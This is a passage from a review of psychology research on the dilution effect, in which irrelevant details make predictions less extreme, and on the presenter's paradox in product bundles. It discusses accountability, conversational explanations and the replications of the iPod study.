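Irrelevant details can improve a grade prediction that starts out too extreme. Suppose that the average GPA is 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, that Robert's study time is two standard deviations below average, and that study time and GPA have a correlation of 0.3. The best linear prediction is 3.0 − 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 = 2.76. Someone who predicts 2.2 from his study time alone and 2.5 after reading about his tennis has moved closer to 2.76. But the tennis gave no reason to change the prediction, so the improvement is partly luck, and someone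 who began at 2.76 would have become less accurate by changing it.

### Going back to fifty-fifty

An average can hide what individuals do. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) recorded the beliefs of 379 participants at the University of Siena over ten rounds of evidence and paid them for accuracy. In the main version, participants read about thefts in a small town and estimated which of two suspects was the thief. Each round, they saw a clue that had a 0.45 probability of pointing to the real thief, 0.30 of pointing to the other suspect, and 0.25 of pointing to neither. Participants knew these probabilities, so they could tell that a clue pointing to neither suspect was useless.

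A useful clue multiplies the odds by 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5. Someone who has seen three more clues against one suspect than against the other should therefore think that suspect is about 77 percent likely to be guilty, and a useless clue should not change this estimate. Yet people often moved the slider to exactly 50 percent after a useless clue, even when their previous estimate was far from it.

Albertazzi and colleagues compared this with two other versions. One used colored balls from urns, with white balls as the useless evidence. The other kept the theft story but replaced each useless clue with a message that there was no new information.

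| Version | How often people revised after useless evidence | Average size of the change | People whose answers best fit a rule of returning to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with useless clues | 76.3% | 14.2 points | 36.7% |
| Urns with white balls | 63.6% | 10.3 points | 21.6% |
| Story with "no information" messages | 61.7% | 5.1 points | 8.9% |

Even when told there was nothing new, people adjusted their estimates more than half the time, but usually by a little, and they almost never returned to exactly 50 percent. So a story does not by itself make people abandon their earlier beliefs. They did so mostly when the useless evidence was an extra detail. People returned to 50 percent more often in the story than with the urns, but the differences were not statistically significant once the researchers grouped the rounds by how strongly the earlier evidence favored one suspect.

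When a useful clue followed a return to 50 percent, people in the story and urn versions tended to revise their estimate as if they were starting from 50 percent. On average, their new estimates were 16 to 19 points away from where they would have been if people had gone back to their earlier belief. The returns to 50 percent therefore do not seem to have been careless answers that people then corrected.

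This suggests another reading of the bead experiment. If a quarter of the participants had gone back to 50 percent after each mixed pair and the rest had not changed their estimates, the average would have fallen from 69.3 to 64.5 and then to 60.9. Those numbers are almost as close to the actual judgments as the averaging model's, although no one in this scenario averages the evidence.

Other experiments with urns have given mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues note that Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found a shift toward 50 percent after useless samples, while LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people who revised their beliefs one step at a time largely ignored neutral evidence. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*, nevertheless list LaBella and Koehler's paper among the replications of dilution. Perhaps the results depend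 on whether people receive the evidence in steps or all at once.

### Where the explanations disagree

Similarity, typicality and averaging all predict dilution when someone learns about a lazy student's plants. They make different predictions about other details:

| Added to "studies three hours a week" | Similarity | Typicality | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useless detail that doesn't suit a lazy student | Less extreme | Less extreme | Less extreme |
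| A useless detail that suits a lazy student | Less extreme, unless people associate it with poor grades | Unchanged or more extreme | Less extreme, if it has any weight |
| A weak sign of poor grades, such as an occasional late assignment | More extreme | More extreme, if it is typical | Less extreme, if it is milder than the current prediction |

Peters and Rothbart's experiments address useless details that fit the student being described, and their conclusion favors the typicality explanation. An averaging model could explain their result only if the detail changed the value or weight of the study hours, which the simple version of the model does not allow.

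A study of faces provides some evidence about weak signs that point in the same direction. Hotaling and colleagues had 19 students decide whether a face belonged to the Jones family or the Smith family. Each face was a computer blend of two men, the heads of the families, and the top and bottom halves could each be weak, medium or strong evidence for one family. The halves were either lined up normally or shifted sideways.

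Suppose the strong half of a face alone justifies 80 percent confidence that the face is a Jones, and the weak half alone justifies 60 percent. If the halves are independent evidence, the combined odds are 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or about 86 percent. Averaging gives 70 percent, which is lower than the 80 percent for the strong half alone. When the halves were out of line, students were less accurate with a strong and a weak half than with the strong half alone. When two weak halves were in their normal position, students did better than with the stronger of the two alone. A plain average without an initial impression cannot explain that improvement.

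The differences were small, a few percentage points at most, and the researchers chose, after seeing the data, the test that showed dilution for the misaligned faces. They suggest that people sometimes see a normal face as a whole, which combines the evidence properly, and sometimes switch their attention between its halves, which has the same effect as averaging. In their model, people take in the whole face about 30 percent of the time when the halves line up and never when they don't.

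The bead results are hard to explain by similarity. Box A is 70 percent white, and the samples went from 100 to 75 to 67 percent white. If people had judged by how closely the sample resembled the box, they should have become more confident in Box A as red beads appeared, but they became less confident. Similarity could still explain the decline if people thought of Box A simply as "the white box" and saw every red bead as a feature that did not belong.

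## Accountability and the assumption that information is relevant

People who expect to defend a judgment often think harder before making it, and in several of Tetlock's earlier experiments this improved their judgments. In a legal task, accountable people remembered more of the evidence and did not give extra weight to whatever came first. In another task, they predicted other people's answers to a personality test more accurately and judged their own accuracy more realistically. Tetlock and Boettger expected this extra thought to make judgments worse when most of the evidence is useless, because people who try to consider everything will also give weight to irrelevant facts.

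### The taped interview

The 160 students who predicted Robert's grades also read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated how likely he was to be a child abuser. On the 11-point scale, the midpoint of 6 meant that he was no more or less likely than anyone else. Some students learned that David had violent sadomasochistic fantasies and a serious drinking problem. Others learned that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a neighborhood school. The useless details were that he had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing, liked to tell jokes and rarely backed down on a matter of principle.

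Half of the students expected to explain themselves. Before showing them any evidence, the experimenters told them they would be interviewed about the types of information people use to form impressions, and asked them to sign a form allowing a tape recording. The experimenters told the other half that their answers were confidential and that even the experimenter would not know who had given them.

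Students received the diagnostic information alone, with the useless details, with evidence for the opposite conclusion, or with more evidence for the same conclusion. In the version where Robert studied three hours a week, the added supporting evidence was that he found most of his courses boring and would not give up a relaxed life for a high-powered career.

Tetlock and Boettger measured how far each prediction was from the midpoint, which was a GPA of 3.0 for Robert and a rating of 6 for David. The distance was about the same whether the evidence pointed up or down, so they combined the two directions. Each figure below is an average over 20 people.

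| Information | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Child abuse, not accountable | Child abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic only | 0.575 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With useless details | 0.315 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With opposing evidence | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| With more supporting evidence | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

The useless details made unaccountable students' grade predictions 45 percent less extreme and accountable students' 82 percent less extreme. For David, the reductions were 38 and 82 percent. Accountable students who read about tennis and cheerfulness predicted nearly average grades for Robert, however much he studied. The useless details moved their predictions closer to the average than real opposing evidence moved those of unaccountable students.

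### Why this is not just caution

When the accountable students had only the diagnostic information, their predictions were slightly more extreme than those of the other students. When they had more supporting evidence, their predictions were more extreme again, by a full point in David's case. People who have to defend a prediction might prefer a safe one near the middle of the scale, but that preference alone can't explain these results, because it should have made the accountable students more moderate whatever they read.

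The accountable students reported slightly less confidence in both tasks, so the interview may have made them less sure. But it moved their predictions toward the middle only when the evidence included something that could have that effect.

The averaging formula can describe the effect of accountability as a change in weights. If predictions are measured as distances from the average, a useless detail has a value of 0. Let W be the total weight of everything the judge had before the details, including the initial impression, and let w be the total weight of the details. The prediction then shrinks to W / (W + w) of its earlier size. The unaccountable students' grade predictions shrank to 55 percent, so w is about 0.8 times W. The accountable students' shrank to 18 percent, so w is about 4.6 times W. The same calculation for David gives 0.6 and 4.7. On this reading, the accountable students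 gave four useless facts more than four times the weight of everything else.

If accountability changed only the weight of the added material, the same weights should also apply to useful evidence. They do for Robert. The unaccountable students' predictions rose from 0.575 to 0.67, which implies a value of 0.79 for the supporting evidence, and the accountable students' rose from 0.62 to 0.78, which implies 0.81. The two values for David agree less well, at 3.1 and 3.9.

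The result for the opposing evidence does not fit this calculation. At 4.6 times the weight, that evidence should have led the accountable students to predict below-average grades for a student who studied 31 hours a week, but their predictions stayed just above average. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it also assumes that two useful facts have the same combined weight as four useless ones.

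### What the students wrote

In the thoughts they wrote down before predicting Robert's grades, many accountable students tried hard to find meaning in the useless details. One decided that Robert was emotionally unstable because he had never dated anyone for more than two months, and that his grades would suffer. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial and also expected poor grades. A third thought that a person who plays sports must have a lot of energy, and so expected good grades.

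These interpretations differ, so if people added up the evidence, some would raise their predictions and others would lower them, and the average prediction might hardly change. If people average the evidence instead, even a mild sign of poor grades can make a prediction of very poor grades less extreme. Reading too much into details therefore produces dilution most easily when people also average.

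Two coders scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A thought with a single theme, such as that Robert does nothing but study, gets a low score. Recognizing different sides of a person raises the score, and explaining how they affect each other raises it further. Among students who read the useless details about Robert, the accountable ones averaged 2.10 and the others 1.50. Among students who knew only how long he studied, the averages were 1.35 and 1.40, presumably because there was so little to think about. All four averages are low, so even the more complex thoughts were fairly simple.

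Tetlock and Boettger proposed that accountability makes people think in more complex ways, which leads to more dilution. Some of the evidence supports this. Among students who read useless details, those with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 in both tasks. Among students who read more supporting evidence, the correlation was weakly positive and could have been due to chance.

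But complexity explained only part of the effect of accountability. In the useless-details condition, controlling for complexity weakened the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction from −0.36 to −0.21 for Robert, and from −0.35 to −0.23 for David. Neither correlation was still statistically significant, but more than half of each remained, and with 40 people in each comparison, a modest drop can be enough to lose significance.

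Complexity also did not account for dilution among the unaccountable students, so the ordinary effect needs another explanation. Tetlock and Boettger measured complexity but did not manipulate it, and they accept that their analysis does not prove that complex thinking is the cause. A student who has already decided that tennis matters will write about tennis, and the coders may score those thoughts as more complex.

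Highhouse and colleagues did not replicate dilution in grade predictions, which also casts doubt on the 45 percent reduction among unaccountable students. They tested only the basic effect, so their results don't show whether expecting an interview can produce dilution in people who would not otherwise show it.

### Different kinds of accountability

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers discuss how to hold intelligence analysts responsible for their work. They describe accountability as a set of conditions, including who must answer to whom, for what, and with what consequences. Research has found that accountability can improve people's probability estimates and make them take unwelcome evidence more seriously. It can also make them defensive, or more willing to keep investing in a failing course of action.

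Process accountability means answering for how one reached a conclusion, while outcome accountability means answering for whether the conclusion was right. Tetlock and Boettger's students expected questions about the information they had used, which is closer to process accountability. This gave them a reason to find some use for every fact. People who expected a reward for accurate predictions might have less reason to do so, but the experiment did not test that. Tetlock and Mellers note a common worry that process accountability will lead analysts to spend their effort convincing superiors that their methods are rigorous.

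Auditors are normally accountable for their work, and their files contain many facts that have no bearing on a particular question. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006) write in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* that earlier studies of auditors had found dilution but no effect of accountability on its size. They repeated the test with internal auditors and found dilution, but this time accountability affected both how often it occurred and how large it was. The level to which the auditors expected to report made no significant difference.

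One possible reason for the mixed results is that auditors who routinely justify their work may already feel accountable in the "unaccountable" condition, so an added instruction changes little.

### Useless details as part of a conversation

Tetlock and Boettger also suggested that dilution might not be an error. Participants may treat the experiment as a conversation and apply the philosopher Paul Grice's norm that what people say should be relevant. If the researcher mentions that Robert plays tennis, a sensible listener may conclude that tennis has something to do with his grades. A listener who expects to discuss the case later has even more reason to look for the connection.

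This could explain why people call a detail useless in a pretest and then use it in an experiment. Pretest participants are asked whether the detail is useful, so they know that it might not be. In the experiment, participants get the detail as part of the description of Robert, and nobody asks them whether it is useful.

But a listener who assumes that tennis is relevant still doesn't know whether Robert's grades are better or worse than his study time suggests, so the conversational account needs another step to explain why predictions become more moderate. One possibility, described by Madsen and colleagues, is that people think the detail matters in some way they don't understand, so they treat all the evidence as noisier and change their beliefs less. A listener might also hear the extra facts as a qualification. If someone says that Robert studies three hours a week and then mentions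 his honesty and cheerfulness, the speaker may seem to be saying that there is more to him than his study habits.

Tetlock and Boettger thought that dilution should disappear if the added facts were so irrelevant that nobody could connect them to the question, such as communal violence in Burundi or methane storms on Jupiter. A listener would give such facts no weight and might doubt the speaker's sanity. This prediction does not distinguish the conversational account from its rivals, because any explanation would imply that people ignore storms on Jupiter when they predict a student's grades.

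The 1989 experiment provides some evidence against the conversational account. The experimenters told every student that they might or might not find the information useful, which should have weakened the assumption of relevance, yet even the unaccountable students showed dilution. Tetlock and Boettger returned to the question with Lerner in a 1996 paper subtitled "Judgmental bias, conversational convention, or a bit of both?"

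### Telling people that some information may not matter

The conversational account is part of a larger argument that many supposed errors in judgment come from the strategies people use to understand each other in conversation, as Slugoski and Wilson (1998) describe in *Contribution of conversation skills to the production of judgmental errors*. If so, dilution should shrink when people have reason to think the normal rules of conversation do not apply.

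Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested whether dilution depends on people assuming that the information they are given is relevant. Participants judged a product after reading positive or negative information about it, and some also read nondiagnostic information, which was useless for the judgment. Beforehand, half of the participants learned that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. The nondiagnostic information diluted the judgments of participants who had not been warned, but Igou and Bless found no dilution among those who had.

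The conversational account predicts this, but a warning can remove an effect without showing what caused it. Telling people that some facts are irrelevant also hints at how to do the task well. People who had been diluting their judgments for some other reason, such as comparing the product with a mental picture of a good one, could then ignore the extra facts.

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Kemmelmeier (2004) found that such hints do not always work. In three experiments with 259 people in total, instructions to distinguish diagnostic from nondiagnostic information did not reduce dilution. It disappeared only when participants removed the nondiagnostic items before judging. If people used the details only because they assumed the researcher meant them to, the instructions should have prevented dilution. Kemmelmeier concluded that the problem is perceptual, and that a detail affects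 the impression as long as it remains among the information being judged.

Meyvis and Janiszewski's *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits* (2002) found that irrelevant product information weakened people's belief that the product would provide a benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. This is hard to explain as trust that the speaker would give only relevant information.

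Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, challenged Igou and Bless's explanation. His reanalysis of their data gave it weak support, if any, and a new experiment with 224 people gave it none. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, indicated that dilution occurs whether or not the conversational norm is at work. In his experiment, dilution appeared only among people with a high "personal need for structure", meaning a preference for clear and orderly situations.

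Igou defended the original study in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and argued that Kemmelmeier's own motivational explanation had limitations. Kemmelmeier rejected these objections in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* (2007) but agreed that the role of motivation was still an open question.

The evidence against the conversational account as the main explanation is fairly strong because it comes from several methods. The positive finding about need for structure is weaker because it comes from a single experiment, and it is not obvious how it fits with the accountability results. People who like structure might be expected to form simple impressions, but Tetlock and Boettger found the most dilution among accountable people, who thought in more complex ways. Perhaps dilution can happen in more than one way.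 Some people may form a clear impression that extra details make less clear, while others may think so hard about the details that they give them too much weight.

The perceptual account also has difficulties. In an experiment with 78 people, published in Chinese, details typical of a person's category diluted predictions, although Peters and Rothbart had argued that such details need not do so. The only details that had no effect were atypical ones that also scored low on a separate measure of how diagnostic they were.

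### Useless testimony

Kemmelmeier also argued that dilution occurs where there is no particular speaker, or where the speaker may be trying to deceive. An auditor, for example, cannot assume that a client's information is relevant or even honest. The objection is reasonable, but people reading a file may still suppose that whoever compiled it had a reason to include each item.

The murder case that Madsen and colleagues used has a similar weakness. Participants could still think that an investigator had written down the defendant's long strides and bright clothes for a reason, because witnesses use such features to identify people.

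In a second study, Madsen and colleagues tested whether the source of a useless statement matters. They asked 100 people how convinced a jury would be that Siem had assaulted the victim, first based on his threats alone and then with the statement about his walk and clothes added. The statements came from two witnesses, a social worker with a reputation for being trustworthy and a drug user with a serious personality disorder.

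| Who described the threats | Who described the strides and clothes | Before testimony | After the threats | After both statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker | Drug user | 57.4 | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| Drug user | Social worker | 64.2 | 56.1 | 58.6 |

When the social worker described the threats, the drug user's useless statement removed more than half of the resulting increase in how convinced people thought the jury would be. When the drug user described the threats, people thought the jury would be less convinced than before, and the social worker's useless statement made no significant difference. Because there was no increase to dilute in the second case, the comparison doesn't show that reliable witnesses prevent dilution.

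Some participants explained their answers. In the group where the social worker described the threats, 11 of the 50 said the extra witness would make no difference and 13 said she would. One thought that "maybe the prosecution loses some credibility" by calling a witness with nothing substantial to say. This is still a conversational inference, but it differs from the one Igou and Bless studied. The participant saw that the testimony was irrelevant instead of assuming it was relevant. This lowered the participant's opinion of the side that had presented it, as sometimes happens when a speaker offers a weak argument.

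The amount of diagnostic evidence also matters in jury cases. In two mock-juror experiments, researchers added positive, negative or neutral information about a defendant's character to a criminal case. This information changed people's attitudes to the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. The case contained more diagnostic evidence than most dilution experiments provide, so in the second experiment the researchers varied the amount. The character information diluted judgments only when there was little diagnostic evidence.

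The averaging formula predicts this pattern. If useless details have a total weight of 1 and the rest of the evidence also has a weight of 1, the judgment keeps half its strength. If the rest has a weight of 10, it keeps about 91 percent. Tetlock and Boettger's students had one fact about Robert's studying and four about the rest of his life, which is close to the most favorable condition for dilution. Tetlock and Boettger also told their students what to answer if they had no useful information, while the mock-juror researchers gave participants no such midpoint.

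### How to prevent dilution

Making people accountable made dilution worse in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, even though accountability is an obvious remedy for careless judgment. Kemmelmeier's 2004 experiments suggest that telling people to separate useful information from useless information is not enough to prevent dilution, and Meyvis and Janiszewski's results suggest that recognizing the difference is not enough either. Igou and Bless had some success with a warning, although Kemmelmeier disputes their analysis.

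Removing the useless items worked in Kemmelmeier's experiments. A manager could cross out the irrelevant parts of a job application before rating it, or ask a colleague to do so. But this works only if people can tell which items are useless. If they also remove a weak but genuine clue, they lose useful information.

In a second experiment in the Chinese-language paper, participants had to explain their judgment to others, be unbiased, consider the opposite of their conclusion, focus on their own values, or focus on the impression they would make. Another group had no particular aim. Only considering the opposite eliminated dilution.

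This is surprising, because thinking about the opposite outcome might be expected to make a prediction more moderate. The researchers suggested that considering the opposite gives people a reference point they can use to correct their judgment by contrast. A related explanation, based on the similarity account, is that useless details make Robert a worse match for both the typical good student and the typical poor one, and someone who has to picture both may notice that the details don't favor either.

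None of these remedies corrects a prediction that was already too extreme before the useless details were added. To correct it, a judge would also have to ask how well study time alone predicts grades.

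## Product bundles and the presenter's paradox

Tetlock and Boettger deliberately chose useless details about Robert, but the extras that companies add to an offer are usually worth something. One of the researchers behind the presenter's paradox was on a plane when, after a two-hour wait, the airline announced a mechanical problem and moved everyone to another aircraft. To placate the passengers, it handed out packets containing a $35 coupon for future travel, a coupon for an amenity such as a meal or a premium drink, and a 25-cent phone card, enough for about five minutes of long-distance calls. She thought the phone card looked cheap. It added 25 cents to the packet's value, but it may have made the whole gift look worse.

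### Earlier studies of bundles

Marketing researchers had applied the averaging model to products long before this. In 1976, Troutman and Shanteau asked whether consumers add or average what they know about a product. In 1991, Gaeth, Levin, Chakraborty and Levin used Anderson's approach to study product bundles. Weaver and colleagues cite both papers as evidence for averaging.

In a 1994 study by Yadav, some consumers rated a bed that people in a pretest had found excellent. Others rated the same bed together with a moderately good chest, and gave the set a lower rating than the first group gave the bed. Consumers also preferred an excellent computer alone to the same computer with a moderately good printer. Yadav describes the process as anchoring and adjustment, in which buyers start from one item and then move their judgment up or down for the others. This resembles the step-by-step version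 of the averaging formula, in which each new item moves the rating part of the way toward its own value.

These ratings aren't necessarily mistaken. People who rate a set of furniture may think they are being asked how good the pieces are on average, and the chest is worse than the bed. Asking for a price is a better test, because a buyer who gets both the bed and the chest owns more than one who gets only the bed.

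Extras can also put buyers off without making the product seem less valuable. Simonson, Carmon and O'Curry found in 1994 that fewer people wanted a Pillsbury brownie mix when it came with the chance to buy a Doughboy collector's plate for $5.95 plus shipping. People did not think the brand was worth less, but they felt that buying it would be harder to justify and easier to criticize. Most people did not want the plate, whereas Weaver and colleagues studied extras that people would mildly like.

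### Four offers

In each of their first four studies, some participants acted as presenters and chose whether to offer a strong item alone or with a weaker one. Other participants, the evaluators, saw one of the two versions and judged it.

| Offer | Evaluators | Strong item alone | With the weaker item | Presenters who added the weaker item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod, with or without a free song | 42 | $242.19 | $176.71 | 11 of 12 |
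| Hotel with a five-star pool, with or without a three-star restaurant | 151 | $108.80 | $92.45 | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine, with or without two hours of community service (severity, 1–7) | 112 | 5.83 | 5.22 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship, with or without $15 for textbooks (generosity, 1–7) | 63 | 4.29 | 3.34 | 32 of 50 |

The participants in the iPod study were American users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Presenters wanted customers to think the package was valuable. Evaluators imagined buying a gift for a friend and named the most they would pay. Those who saw the package with the free song offered $65 less than those who saw it without the song.

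That is a large drop for an extra worth about a dollar. If people average in dollars and value the song at $1, the song would need about 27 percent of the total weight to lower the price that much, which seems like a lot for one song beside an iPod. Some buyers may instead have inferred that a player sold with a single free song could not be very good. To check this, the researchers tested whether the drop depended on people's familiarity with iPods and found that it did not. But they had familiarity ratings from fewer than 30 people, so they could have detected only a very large difference.

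In the hotel study, presenters imagined owning a beachfront hotel and advertising it to students at their university. Most listed both the pool and the restaurant. They expected students to pay $99.22 a night if the advertisement mentioned both and $93.13 if it mentioned only the pool. The first estimate was about $7 too high and the second almost $16 too low, so their main error was underestimating how attractive the pool would be by itself.

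The researchers also asked whether the restaurant added to the offer or detracted from it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Presenters' answers averaged 4.5, and customers' averaged 3.81, which is close to the neutral point of 4. So customers who saw the restaurant did not feel strongly that it made the hotel worse, although they offered less for a room than customers who saw only the pool.

Part of the $16 difference may reflect reasonable inference. A beachfront hotel that mentions only its pool may well have a restaurant too, and a customer could assume it is good, so learning that it has three stars is mildly bad news. This explanation does not work for the littering penalty, because a driver who reads the sign knows the whole penalty.

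Road signs gave the researchers the idea for the littering study. Michigan's signs listed the penalty for hitting a construction worker as 15 years in jail plus a $7,500 fine, and Illinois's listed 14 years plus $10,000. The fine looks small next to 15 years in jail. The government employees' task was to reduce littering, so some who chose the penalty with community service may have liked the idea of offenders doing useful work and given little thought to how severe the sign would seem.

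The scholarship study used money for both parts of the bundle, so nobody had to compare dollars with hours of work. Students who imagined winning $1,750 for tuition plus $15 for textbooks found the scholarship less generous than did students who imagined winning only the $1,750. They also expected to be less happy about it (5.76 versus 6.38) and to work less hard to win it again (4.41 versus 5.06). As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously shown that adding money to a bundle could make people value it less.

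A $15 book allowance may seem stingy when a single textbook can cost several times as much. If students saw it as a small insult, they would have lowered their rating even if they were adding the items' values instead of averaging them. The study had no group that rated the $15 by itself, so it cannot show that students considered it mildly good. The same problem affects the phone card, although economists would say that 25 cents is better than nothing.

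### Pieces and wholes

Weaver and colleagues attribute the paradox to the different tasks of presenters and evaluators. Presenters tend to consider items one at a time (piecemeal processing), while evaluators tend to form one overall impression (holistic processing). Presenters may also be more aware of what each item costs.

This explanation predicts that presenters will leave out irrelevant material. Someone who wants to convince others that her grades are good, for example, is unlikely to mention that she plays tennis. Weaver and colleagues report that preliminary research in their laboratory supported this prediction. Presenters are more likely to err by including material that is slightly good.

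If the difference depends on how people think, changing how they think should change their judgments, whatever their role. To test this, the researchers gave the scholarship task to 102 students. They asked some to form a general impression of the scholarship and others to memorize its components for later recall. Earlier research had found that people connect items when forming an impression but keep them separate when trying to remember them.

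| Evaluators' instruction | Happiness, tuition only | Happiness, tuition and $15 | Willingness to work, tuition only | Willingness to work, tuition and $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an impression | 6.00 | 4.85 | 5.70 | 4.00 |
| Memorize the components | 6.44 | 6.69 | 5.78 | 5.69 |

The $15 for books made the scholarship less attractive to evaluators who formed an impression, but had no significant effect on its attractiveness to those who memorized the components. The instruction also affected presenters, with 21 of 27 adding the book money after memorizing the components, compared with 13 of 30 after forming an impression.

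The results fit the explanation, but each group had only about 11 evaluators. Every group also received an instruction, so the comparison with ordinary judgments depends on the earlier scholarship study. Besides separating the components, memorizing makes people look carefully at an amount they might otherwise have noticed only as oddly small.

In another study, the researchers used a questionnaire to find people who already tended to think in one way or the other. It measured promotion focus, a concern with pursuing gains, and prevention focus, a concern with avoiding losses. In earlier research using large letters made up of small ones, people with a promotion focus were quicker to identify the large letter, and those with a prevention focus were quicker to identify the small ones. The researchers therefore expected a strong prevention focus to make evaluators consider the parts separately,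 and a strong promotion focus to help presenters see the whole.

Evaluators with a strong prevention focus gave the scholarship an average rating of 4.63 without the book money and 4.80 with it. Those with a weak prevention focus rated it 5.86 without the money and 3.67 with it. The results for presenters were less clear. Eight of the 24 with a strong promotion focus left out the book money, compared with three of the 23 with a weak one. The researchers report a correlation of −0.26 across 52 presenters and call it significant, but it is significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-sided test.

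### Rating the whole portfolio first

The last of the seven studies tested a way to help presenters. The 102 participants imagined they were film directors applying for a job who had made one five-star film and one three-star film. They predicted how favorably the production company would view their portfolio if it included only the better film and if it included both. Half rated the single film first, which the researchers expected to make them think about the individual films. The other half rated the pair first, to make them think about the portfolio as a whole.

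| Order of questions | Better film only | Both films |
|---|---|---|
| Better film first | 6.10 | 6.58 |
| Both films first | 7.06 | 6.48 |

People who started with the better film thought the weaker one would help, whereas those who started with both films thought it would hurt. When asked directly, the second group was also more likely to say that the three-star film would detract (3.86 against 4.5 on the scale from 1 to 7). Weaver and colleagues conclude that thinking about the whole package helps presenters predict how evaluators will see it.

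At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because the preprint gives a mean of 7.06 on a scale that ends at 7. A simpler explanation for the pattern could also be that people tend to give a higher number the second time, whatever the question. In both groups, the second rating was higher than the first, by 0.48 and 0.58 points. Comparing only the first ratings avoids this problem, and there the portfolio with both films did better, at 6.48 against 6.10. The direct question about the weaker film is better evidence for the method, but people answered it after the ratings and may have wanted to be consistent with them.

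In a follow-up with about 20 people, participants preferred the portfolio with one film whether they took the company's point of view or their own. Looking at the whole package therefore seemed to matter more than imagining someone else's opinion.

### What the original samples can show

Only 12 people acted as presenters in the iPod study, but 11 of them added the song. If people were equally likely to choose either package, at least 11 of 12 would add the song only about 0.3 percent of the time. The result is enough to show that most people would add the song, though the true proportion could be anywhere from about 60 percent to nearly everyone. Across the four studies, 122 of 166 presenters chose the larger package, so there is little doubt that presenters tend to favor it.

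The other half, that evaluators value the larger package less, is harder to establish because it depends on differences between groups whose answers varied widely. In the iPod study, the drop of $65 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about $4 to $127, so the data are compatible with either a trivial effect or a very large one.

The p-values for the evaluators' ratings in the first four studies are about 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the extra item had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. All four results are significant, but none by a wide margin. If each study had a 60 percent chance of detecting a real effect, all four would succeed about 13 percent of the time. A few failures would have been more typical, so there is some reason to wait for larger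 studies.

The weakest evidence comes from a test of whether evaluators simply dislike having more information. The researchers compared a hotel that advertised a five-star pool with one that advertised a five-star pool and a five-star restaurant. People offered $110.00 for the first and $118.63 for the second. Because adding a five-star restaurant did not lower the price people offered, the researchers concluded that the weaker restaurant had caused the earlier drop. But the test had only 19 participants, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from a drop of about $46 to a rise of about $63, so the test could easily have missed a $16 drop like the one in the main hotel study.

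Weak items are still a more plausible explanation than length. Other research on averaging finds that more items of equal quality make a rating more extreme, and the evaluators' answers moved in that direction. The data from the 19 participants add very little support for this explanation.

### Repeating the iPod study

Krüger and colleagues repeated the iPod study with 120 people on the same website and added conditions to separate the effect of a person's role from the effect of seeing one package or two. Krüger (2015) gives the full results in *The Relativity of Consumer Decision Making*. The 40 evaluators who judged one package before seeing the other offered $131.65 for the iPod alone and $147.50 for the iPod with the song. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction to the original study's.

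The agency Speero ran a larger version with 596 people and published it on its website instead of in a scientific journal. Participants saw a photograph of the iPod, either alone or with a graphic that advertised one free song. They offered $183.42 without the song and $172.35 with it. This time the song seemed to lower their offers, but the difference was again not significant (p = 0.17).

| Study | People who judged one package | Change in price with the song | 95% confidence interval |
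|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and colleagues | 42 | −$65 | −$127 to −$4 |
| Krüger | 40 | +$16 | −$42 to +$74 |
| Speero | 596 | −$11 | −$27 to +$5 |

Krüger's sample was as small as the original one, so the study could have missed a moderate drop. Speero's result rules out a drop anywhere near $65, at least for the people and photographs in its study. If the true drop is $11 and people's answers vary as much as Speero's participants' did, a study would need more than 1,200 people per version of the package for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

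A rough average of the three results, weighted by precision, is a drop of about $13, with a confidence interval from a drop of $27 to a rise of $2. Speero's study gets almost 90 percent of the weight. The free song may therefore lower the price a little, but there is no good evidence for a drop of a quarter, as in the original. A drop of $11 would require the song to have only about 6 percent of the weight in an average, which is much easier to believe than 27 percent.

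The paradox requires that adding the song make the package less attractive to buyers, and for the iPod this is now doubtful. If the song made no difference to buyers, presenters who added it would only be wasting a dollar per package.

### Other products and law professors

Speero also tested six other offers, each with about 600 people: a stand mixer, an inkjet printer, a digital camera, a one-hour massage, a night in a hotel in Cancun and an all-inclusive trip to Italy. In five of them, the version with a cheap extra did slightly worse, but Speero called the support for the paradox weak. It found no consistent difference between physical products and experiences. It also suspected a problem with the printer test, because answers varied far more in one group than in the other.

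The camera was the exception. People valued it about $50 more when it came with a spare battery, the biggest difference in any of the six tests. A battery is worth much less than a camera, so if people averaged the prices of the two items, their estimate should have fallen. Speero points out that the camera offer was the only one with a picture of the extra, which may have made people feel they were getting more. Photographers would also otherwise have to buy a spare battery, and perhaps people are more likely to add the price of an item when they can easily imagine paying for it.

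The best support for the paradox outside the original paper comes from Weaver and Garcia, who also co-wrote the original. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* (2018), they asked law professors to judge candidates for law faculty jobs. When the professors saw only one candidate, adding publications in middle-tier journals to one in a higher-tier journal lowered the evaluation. Law professors know what such publications are worth and judge candidates as part of their work, so the effect is not limited to people guessing the price of an unfamiliar product.

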